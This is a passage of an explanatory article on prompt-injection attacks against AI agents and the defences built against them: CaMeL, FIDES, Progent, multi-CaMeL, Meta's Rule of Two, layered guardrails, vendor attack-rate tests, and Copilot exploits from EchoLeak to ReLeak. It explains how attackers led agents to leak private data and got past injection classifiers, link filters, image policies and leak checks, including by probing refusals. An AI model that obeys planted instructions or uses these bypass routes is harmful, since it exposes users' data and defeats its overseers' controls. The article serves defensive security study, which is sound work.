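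The experiment had 480 runs, 30 for each of 16 versions of the attack. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them, or 88 per cent (89 in the paper's abstract). In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user looked harmless, so a check on the agent's answers would have missed the leak. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

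These figures count requests to the server, whether or not they contained the key. When the attack used a single request, that request nearly always contained the key. In half the runs, the attack told the agent to send the key in four pieces. For those runs, the paper reports a leak within the first request in 26 per cent of runs but within the first three in only 16 per cent, which is impossible by its own definition.

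Lan and colleagues then tried defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web text | 67% |
| Tags and instruction together | 57% |
| Allow-list of four domains | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 0% |

The difference is large, but the test was easy for the network rules. The researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the allow-list, so the list was almost certain to block it. The filter looked for words such as "collect", which the attack address contained. The experiment did not test attacks like those on Superhuman and Claude, which got past allow-lists by using domains that were on them.

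The experiment was also a hard test for defenses written into the prompt, because the model was small and the key was in plain view. Lan and colleagues suggest that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but recent models have mostly resisted simple attacks like these. The experiment still shows that a sentence in a prompt isn't a hard rule, since the same model with the same warning obeyed the attacker in two runs out of three.

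An allow-list treats all data alike, though. If it lets an agent send tax documents to the user's accountant, it also lets the agent send them to a stranger who uses the same email service. The software can only separate the two cases if it tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it.

### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the mail

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a system of this kind, CaMeL, in the March 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on a two-model design that Willison suggested in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

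Suppose again that a user asks for a summary of their unread email, and that a stranger's message tells the assistant to find the tax documents and forward them. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the unread emails, has them summarised and shows the summary to the user.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the emails and stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
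3. The interpreter passes the emails to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model can only return text or, if the program asks for it, a value in a fixed format such as an email address.
4. The interpreter shows the summary to the user, and the program ends.

Only the quarantined model reads the stranger's message. The message may trick it into writing a wrong summary, but the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one.

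A fixed plan doesn't stop an attacker from changing the recipient when the task itself involves sending. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the tax documents to their accountant, whose address is in a recent email. A planted message could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the agent would then send the attacker the documents without departing from its plan. Willison's 2023 design had this gap, which he didn't notice until the CaMeL paper described it.

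CaMeL closes the gap by attaching labels, which it calls capabilities, to every value. A label records where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from another inherits its label. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. In the accountant example, the address came from an email that anyone could have written, so the policy can stop the message or ask the user about it, unless the user already trusts the address.

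The design could also improve privacy. The quarantined model's job is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer might do it. The company that runs the privileged model would then never see the emails.

### FIDES lets the agent look, at a price

CaMeL's privileged model must write its program before the emails are read. Two months after CaMeL, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one tool call, sees the result and chooses the next. FIDES replaces the untrusted parts of each result with placeholders. The model can pass a placeholder on, for instance to put an email's text into a message, without reading the hidden content.

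The model may also ask to see the hidden text. If it does, the software marks the whole conversation as untrusted and from then on blocks tool calls that could have serious consequences.

FIDES has two kinds of label. One records whether outsiders could have influenced the data, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data x and y, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

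readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The software sends a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything the message is based on. Suppose the user and the accountant may read the tax documents, and the user and a stranger may read the stranger's email. Only the user may read both, so the software won't send a text based on both to the stranger or the accountant. This could be a nuisance if the user wants the accountant's opinion on the stranger's email.

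The list of readers protects against theft, but it wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter that OpenAI's attacking model got an agent to send, because the letter contained nothing secret. FIDES would have blocked the letter using the first kind of label, because the agent wrote it after reading an outsider's email.

An agent sometimes needs information from an email to choose its next step. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of their last three emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no and show the main model only that answer. An outsider may have influenced the answer, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. The software can therefore let the agent create the entry while keeping the details hidden from the main model.

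Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, and never with the policies on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes in that last case, but the researchers read them and judged them to be scoring mistakes. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

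| AgentDojo workplace | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

In 2024, Rehberger recommended that OpenAI stop automatic tool use once untrusted text enters the chat. The "policies on" column for the ordinary agent is close to a test of that rule. The rule also blocked every attack, but the agent then failed four out of five Slack tasks. FIDES lets the agent complete more tasks by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation for longer. A better model also helps. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

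The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer protecting a real inbox doesn't know which fields attackers will use, so they would have to label more fields as untrusted. That would probably block more useful work than the table shows.

### Progent writes a list of permitted calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs no labels. It uses a small language for rules about tools and their inputs, such as "allow Slack messages, but only to Alice". Software checks every tool call against the current rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The system can be added to an existing agent without changing how the agent works.

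Progent has a language model write the rules for each task. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to carry out the to-do list in an email she has sent herself. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to her Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow those actions too. One of the recent emails contains a planted command to forward the inbox, which could lead the model to propose a rule that allows sending email to an outsider.

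A planted email can therefore influence the model that writes the rules. To limit the damage, Progent uses a solver, a program that works out by logic whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, somebody has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect at once. On AgentDojo only 6 per cent of changes needed approval, few enough that a user might read them. But permission to post on Slack and permission to forward the inbox both arrive as requests for approval, and a user who grants the wrong one undoes the protection.

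Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, according to its developers. It also remained effective in AutoDojo, where adapting the attack didn't make it more successful. Because Progent doesn't track where data came from, a rule that lets the agent send Alice a message doesn't limit what the message can contain.

### What they stop and what they cost

Two 2026 papers that present competing systems also include new tests of earlier ones. *SecureClaw* tested CaMeL and Progent on all four AgentDojo workplaces. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models, once with its policies on and once with them off.

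| System and test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, all workplaces | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| Progent, all workplaces | 24 of 629 | 61% |
| CaMeL, banking, policies on | 0 of 588 | 38% |
| CaMeL, banking, policies off | 5 of 622 | 67–71% |

*Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents another competitor to CaMeL, also reports that CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks (99.3 per cent) but completes few tasks (31 per cent). Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate much higher, at 67 per cent. The choice of model and policies probably explains much of the gap, since switching the policies off was enough to bring CaMeL's completion rate on the banking tasks to about 67 per cent.

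The banking runs also show that most of CaMeL's protection comes from the fixed plan and the quarantined model. With only these in place and the policies off, fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues point out that two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but nearly halved the number of tasks completed.

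The zeros for CaMeL should be read with caution because all these runs used fixed attacks that newer models often resist unaided. In a later test using attacks from AgentDojo, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted them all with no defence. CaMeL's structure is a better reason to trust it. Because someone else has already written the program, an attacker cannot add a step to it by rewording a message, which can be enough to get past a filter.

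CaMeL is also slow. In 200 AgentDojo cases, *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 82 seconds per case with CaMeL, 10 seconds with its own competing defence and 6 seconds with no defence. CaMeL took longer partly because the model had to write and rewrite its program. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent on a typical task.

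The costs can be higher for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested both designs on 17 such tasks, with up to five attempts at each. CaMeL cost $5.40 in model fees and FIDES cost $76.07. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model that read the screen, which the researchers ran on their own machines.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

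Some users want an outsider's text to decide what the agent does. If a user says "do what the landlord's email asks", no program written before the agent reads the email can contain the right steps. According to Costa and colleagues, tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds make up only 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks, but 43 per cent of its Slack tasks and 44 per cent of its banking tasks.

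CaMeL's privileged model once got around this in a way that defeated the purpose. One banking task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With the policies off, the model wrote a program that read each instruction in the file and called whichever tool it named, so anyone who could change the file could choose the agent's actions. Both successful attacks that Garby and colleagues had expected a fixed plan to prevent came from this task.

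Their own agent, Randori, lets the model mark certain untrusted data as acceptable for a particular step. The model must do this while writing the program, before it sees anything an outsider wrote. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies on. Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

In both cases, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. When the researchers removed the option to accept untrusted data, the attack failed, but so did every honest request of that type. A real bill and a false one get the same label if they arrive in the same way. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit on the whole approach, and it is consistent with AutoDojo's finding that attacks succeed most often when the user doesn't specify the action.

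Developers can still limit what the outsider can choose. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a short list of actions, such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" or "forward the email", so the landlord could choose only from that list. Paying any account the landlord names would need the user's approval. That is reasonable for a payment, but it would be tiresome to approve every other action too.

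### Who writes the rules

A label has no effect until a policy specifies what to do about it, and a policy that suits one company may be wrong for another. The CaMeL paper lists the need to write and maintain policies among its limitations. Willison was "deeply nervous" about any system that expects ordinary users to think about policies, because he finds them hard himself after two decades in the field. He hoped for good defaults and a clear interface.

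Tallam and Miller expect the hundreds of tools in a large organisation to produce inconsistent and duplicated policies. They propose keeping the rules in one place, written in a purpose-built language, and checking actions more strictly if they are hard to undo. They work for a security company and offer little evidence that most tasks would still work under this approach.

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a long task may run for several minutes before the software blocks its last step. CaMeLoT examines the whole program before it starts. It can detect, for example, that a message would go to an address taken from an untrusted source, and then prompt the model to write a better program. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a certain step. To keep the analysis manageable, it includes some paths the program would never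 take, so it may reject safe programs.

Even well-written policies can block work that people want done. Garby and colleagues cite a study of another system, TypeGuard, in which the agent completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of these tasks needed data to move in ways no safe policy would allow. They suggested asking the user in such cases, which brings back the approval prompts that people stop reading.

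### Leaks that the labels miss

Labels follow data from one value to the next, but an agent's actions can also reveal information. If a program fetches a page once for each item on a private list, the owner of the page can count the items. Tallam and Miller mention error messages and the time a step takes as other possible leaks. ZombieAgent and the coffee shop website exploited the same weakness.

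Costa and colleagues decided not to cover such indirect leaks. FIDES guarantees only that secret data won't be copied directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. To prevent every indirect leak, the software would have to forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something private. Leaving indirect leaks uncovered is a sensible compromise for everything but very short secrets.

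The software that tracks the labels can also have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes fails to label a value when a secret determines whether a step runs, and that when it retries after a failed attempt, it loses that attempt's labels. Whether a policy blocked the attempt reveals one bit, and repeated attempts could reveal more. These leaks are harder to exploit than an image address, because an outsider doesn't write the program and would need one with the right structure. They still weaken CaMeL's guarantee, which is its main attraction.

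Randori runs inside a new programming language. Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the language prevents labels from being lost in this way. The proof doesn't cover cases where a developer labels a source wrongly or a model accepts untrusted data too readily.

### Agents that give instructions to other agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more practical failure. Many companies now divide work among several agents, with one in charge that passes tasks to the rest. The paper shows that such a group can be insecure even if CaMeL protects every agent in it. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, is a co-author.

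In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The agent in charge had the records summarised and told a third agent to send the summary to Julie. The planted instruction did not change the first two agents' plans, but it remained in the summary, which was part of the message to the third agent. The third agent treated that whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outsider.

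CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. When another agent writes the request, it may include a stranger's text, which loses its labels once it becomes part of an ordinary sentence. Researchers have proved that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, this can happen in any group of agents working this way if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for passing on instructions and another for passing on tool data with its labels attached. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, so the stranger's text never reaches the next agent's privileged model. The idea resembles the parameterised queries that ended most SQL injection.

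They tested the repair on five models with 949 attacks each, using a version of AgentDojo rebuilt for groups of agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases with no defence, 0.2 per cent when each agent had ordinary CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL did so between agents, and an attacker who knew about that weakness would presumably target it. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating a zero as proof of immunity.

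They also ran a separate set of 112 industrial tasks. Ordinary CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one for those two. Stronger models are evidently better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. The researchers set no policies, so these figures exclude the effect of policies, which had been the larger drawback in the banking tests.

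Designs like these also depend on tools that do one clear thing. A rule for an email tool can check the recipient, but a single command in a computer's shell may read a file, change it and upload it. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent to agents that use a shell, and found no clear reduction in attacks on any of five models. It tested only a simplified gate on commands and doesn't extend the result to the full systems.

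### Taking one ability away

A developer can avoid most of these controls by removing one part of the lethal trifecta. Willison especially recommends this to people who connect tools to an assistant themselves. CaMeL is for developers who build a whole agent, and no company can check every combination of tools its customers might choose.

Meta turned the idea into a rule for its developers on 31 October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

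- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data. It therefore also covers an agent that an outsider tricks into deleting files.

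Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which could follow it in three ways. It could read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could work in a test environment that holds no real data. Or it could have a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient before sending it.

The first option fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account or the friend forwards a stranger's message. The second is useless for a real inbox. The third is the most practical, and it needs no approval for a known recipient. It resembles CaMeL's policy for sending email, except that software can enforce it without tracking where the text came from. Without that tracking, it can't stop Email-Bot from sending the tax documents to the wrong trusted person.

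An agent may also switch between pairs of properties during a session. It might first browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before opening internal files. The order of these steps matters, and so does preventing the agent from switching back. OpenAI's restriction on combining memory with connectors worked in only one direction, and Babo's 2025 attack on ChatGPT used the other.

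Meta says that the rule doesn't replace other precautions. An agent that follows it can still spread false information or make mistakes of its own, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. Meta also expects that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody to approve their actions. It is studying whether a second model could supervise these agents, which would leave the decision to a model again.

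Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper's designs involve the same trade-off, gaining security by deliberately preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks. This suits a company whose agent does one job, such as answering questions about orders, but it suits a general assistant less well, because people buy one for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

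By 2026, AI companies had included this thinking in their advice to customers. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) warns that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. It tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for developers who want to try FIDES.

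Some consumer products also enforce rules outside the model, but these rules are simpler than CaMeL's. Lockdown Mode removes most of ChatGPT's ability to send data, and Claude Cowork checks whose account an upload will reach. Both rules depend on where a request is going, not on which email or document the data came from, so nobody has to label an inbox first.

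## Layered defences in shipped products, up to December 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine simple rules outside the model with trained refusal, classifiers and user confirmation, so an attack has to get past several guardrails before any data leaves. Security engineers call this layered defence, or defence in depth. Several mediocre guardrails can together make a strong defence, but only if they tend to fail on different attacks.

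### What layers add

Suppose an assistant has three guardrails, each of which misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the guardrails are independent, an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. The chance of getting past all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

If one trick defeats all three, every guardrail misses the same attacks, and the figure stays near 10 per cent. Most products probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of attacks that use a trick no guardrail catches, and suppose the guardrails are independent for the rest. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, so it must miss a share q = (0.1 − c) ÷ (1 − c) of the ordinary attacks. The share of all attacks that gets through is

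c + (1 − c) × q³

| Attacks using a trick that defeats all three guardrails | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

A trick used in only one attack in a hundred therefore makes this defence about ten times weaker than simple multiplication suggests. Once somebody publishes the trick, other attackers can copy it, and c rises.

In ShadowLeak, converting the data into another notation got the attack past the model and hid the data from any later check. An injection worded like routine office mail can similarly fool both a classifier and the model, because both rely on the wording. A rule about where an agent may send data doesn't depend on the wording, so developers usually gain more from adding a different kind of guardrail than a second classifier.

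The multiplication also assumes that the attacker cannot tell which of the three guardrails stopped an attempt. With a 10 per cent chance of passing each one, getting past all three then takes 1,000 attempts on average. But an attacker who can see which guardrail stopped an attempt, and can keep the parts that worked, can beat them one at a time in about 30 attempts, 10 for each. Developers therefore have a reason not to explain why they blocked a request, although a user whose honest request fails would like to know.

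Repeated attempts can get past even a good defence. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the probability is about 10 per cent over 100 attempts and about 63 per cent over 1,000. An attacker who sends emails automatically may need very little effort to make 1,000 attempts.

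Layered guardrails also block some of honest users' legitimate actions. If each of three guardrails wrongly stops 5 per cent of these actions, and their errors are independent, together they stop about 14 per cent.

### The layers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The three companies describe broadly similar layers of defence for their browser and email agents. If a stranger emailed to ask for the user's tax documents, these layers would apply in roughly this order.

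| What the guardrail controls | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Automated monitors that look for injections | Classifiers that scan outside text | Classifiers that scan emails and files |
| The model's response | Training against attacks that another model invents | Training on simulated web pages with injections | Training on successful attacks, and reminders to ignore outside instructions |
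| The action | Confirmation, and watch mode on sensitive sites | Confirmation, or an automatic check against the user's request | Confirmation, and rules on which tool calls may follow one another |
| The destination | An index of public web addresses | Rules on which addresses Claude may fetch, and on whose account may receive uploads | Removal of suspicious web addresses |

No single action has to pass every layer in the table. OpenAI's index restricts the addresses that ChatGPT opens, but it doesn't stop an email to the wrong person. Once a planted message has got past the monitors and the model, only the confirmation can keep the tax documents from the attacker, and a user who has chosen "Allow all actions" has removed that too. An attacker therefore faces only the layers on the route they choose, which may be far fewer than the product has.

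The companies also change the layers over time. For example, Anthropic's automatic mode replaced most of the user's approvals, so one more layer now depends on a language model. But that model doesn't see the web pages and files Claude has read.

### Attack rates in the companies' own tests

AI companies report tests like these in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's cards are unusually detailed about prompt injection. When VentureBeat covered the Claude Opus 4.6 card in February 2026, it presented Anthropic as the only AI developer that published such numbers.

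Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but in some cases it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so those results apply to the model alone rather than the whole product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its limits, which should reduce the harm from both accidents and attacks.

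The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports July results in which no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, this result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. In a more general test by Gray Swan that gave attackers 15 attempts, their success rate fell from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. Anthropic's summary of the Opus 5 card lists resistance to prompt injection as the area with the largest safety gains.

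Programming agents also became harder to attack. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attackers with 200 attempts at each scenario had a success rate of 0.41 per cent, compared with 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's September figures for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, measured accidental leaks, without an attacker. In PromptArmor's November ranking, attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.2 in 10.0 per cent of cases. That is far above the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and the 0.41 per cent for Fable 5, although PromptArmor apparently did not adapt its attacks to each model. Its tests used long professional tasks, so the choice of task may matter as much as the attacker's persistence.

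### A layer that added almost nothing

A chart that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 is a rare example of data showing how much one layer of defence contributes. Anthropic tested four models on their own, with the original browser extension's safeguards, and with improved safeguards. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each simulated browsing environment.

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
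|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards reduced successful attacks by about a fifth on the two Sonnet models, but by only a twentieth on Opus 4.5. Each figure is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the reduction for Opus could easily be due to chance. A product that combined Opus with the original safeguards would therefore have gained little protection from the second layer. The improved safeguards reduced successful attacks by at least 80 per cent on every model.

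These percentages are the shares of individual attacks that succeeded, and the attacker made many attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had a 1.4 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about three out of four environments. Other results from Anthropic's cards can help to show whether the attempts are close to independent.

### How much do extra attempts help?

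Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with attacks it considered very strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attacks' success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives the rates after one and 200 attempts for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The table compares these rates with those predicted from the first-attempt rate alone, assuming each attempt is independent.

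| Model | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but overestimates the attacker's success rate for 100 or more. If attempts on Opus 4.6 had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach the success rate that took 200. This is probably because scenarios differ a lot. The attacker succeeds almost at once in some and keeps failing in others however often they try, a difference that doesn't show in an average rate for one attempt.

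Users are safer if their agents do tasks that are hard to attack, but a real attacker can pick an easy one. The safest setting VentureBeat describes for Opus 4.6 is a restricted programming environment, where no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded in more than one case in six. A company that wants to know whether an agent is safe to use therefore needs the attack success rate for its own kind of task, and a single score for the model is of little use.

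Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded against the screen-operating agent from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent when the attacker had 200 attempts. A layer of defence can look much stronger in a count of individual attacks than against one attacker who keeps trying.

Anthropic has since replaced the models in both rows, and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts suggests a large improvement. However, the tests may not have used equally strong attacks, so they are a poor guide to the exact size of the improvement.

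### EchoLeak and three separate bypasses

System cards show how layers perform in tests the developer set up. Microsoft's Copilot assistants have the longest public record of outsiders attacking the layers in a shipped product. Researchers published five sets of flaws in these assistants between June 2025 and December 2026. Each set let an attacker extract private data, and Microsoft has since fixed them all.

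| Name | Published | What the user had to do | Guardrails that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Injection classifier, link removal, list of allowed image sites |
| Reprompt | Early 2026 | Click one link | Built-in check against leaks |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Click one link | Guardrails of the business version |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Click one link | Refusals, protection of memory |
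| ReLeak | December 2026 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Injection classifier, then a different barrier on each route |

Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it before Aim published the details in June, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's email, chats and files for the employee using it. The attacker sent an email that stayed in the victim's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it to help answer a question. Aim called this a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link.

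Microsoft protected Copilot with several layers of defence. A classifier looked for cross-prompt injection attempts, Microsoft's term for instructions hidden in outside material. Other software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a Content-Security-Policy limited the sites from which the browser would load images. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how Aim got past these defences one after another.

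Each layer relied on a wrong assumption. The classifier was designed to catch injections that looked like commands to an AI, but Aim wrote its email as if to a human colleague. The link remover missed some ways of writing a link. The image policy allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams address, but the service at that address would fetch outside pages on request. The browser contacted only Microsoft, and the service then sent the data to an outside server.

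Aim needed a separate bypass for each layer, which made the attack harder to build. It was still easier than multiplying the layers' miss rates would suggest, because Aim could work on the layers one at a time and then combine the bypasses.

Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Microsoft had fixed a similar leak, also in Copilot, in July 2024, after Rehberger found that the assistant could hide data in a link, but that leak required the user to click. No attacker had used EchoLeak by the time it became public, according to techyes' *Security researchers found a zero click vulnerability in microsoft 365 copilot*, a repost of a news item.

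### Attacks that began with a Microsoft link

The security company Varonis found the next three. Each began when the victim clicked a link to a Microsoft site, which made Copilot start acting on the attacker's request. A classifier for outside text is of limited use here, because the request arrives where the user's own words normally go. A filter for suspicious links would probably not flag a Microsoft address either.

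The Reprompt attack affected Copilot Personal, the version for private users. Copilot had a built-in check meant to stop it from sending data out, but Varonis got past it by having Copilot do the same thing twice (Breached.company, 2026). Microsoft had apparently assumed that checking the first request would cover those that followed.

After the first click, the attacker's server sent Copilot further instructions, so inspecting the original link would not have revealed what data the attack would steal. According to Varonis's account, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, the theft continued after the victim closed the chat. The Next Web reports that Microsoft received the report in August 2025 and fixed the flaw in January 2026.

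The SearchLeak attack worked against the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, despite that version's additional guardrails. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists security codes, emails, meeting details and company files among the data an attacker could steal. Varonis combined one AI-specific flaw with two familiar kinds of web flaw. Programmers could have found and fixed the web flaws without solving prompt injection.

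Raters disagreed about how serious SearchLeak was. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called it critical, while Microsoft gave it 6.5 on the standard ten-point scale because the victim had to click. Microsoft also rated it critical on its own scale. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, judging that no interaction was necessary. The disagreement is partly over whether needing a click counts as a layer of defence. It is a weak layer if an attacker can send the link to a whole company, because somebody will probably click it.

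For CoSnitch, Varonis researchers asked Copilot about its own guardrails. Whenever Copilot refused a request, it explained why the request would not work, and the researchers used the explanation to decide which part of the attack to change and what to ask next. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how they eventually learned to build a link that made Copilot run a hidden request immediately.

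That link exposed what the victim had told Copilot, as well as their emails and files if they had connected Gmail or Google Drive. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, the page could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory, and these remained even after the user changed their password. Rehberger had shown the same weakness in ChatGPT's memory in 2024.

Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it about eight months later, in mid-August 2026. OpenAI fixed the similar flaw that Tenable found in ChatGPT in 15 days, but CoSnitch combined three flaws and so was probably more work to fix. Microsoft did not reveal how it fixed CoSnitch. TechRadar guessed that Microsoft had instructed Copilot not to explain its guardrails, which would slow attackers down without repairing the guardrails. Varonis found no evidence that criminals had used CoSnitch.

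### ReLeak's three routes

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the same research team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a sequel to EchoLeak. *ReLeak* presents three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, each of which again began with an email that the victim never opened.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft's injection classifier failed to block any of the three. Copilot then gathered private information that the employee was entitled to see, without asking for further permission. After that, only the controls on outgoing data could stop a leak, and the team got past them using an image, a document and a program.

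The image attack relied on the same kind of misplaced trust as EchoLeak. Copilot included an image in its answer, the browser loaded it through Microsoft's Bing service, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server with the private data in the address. SearchLeak had used a similar channel through Bing, according to SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site. Cato reported its findings from the end of July, after Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak, so the repair probably closed one way of using Bing as a relay but not all of them.

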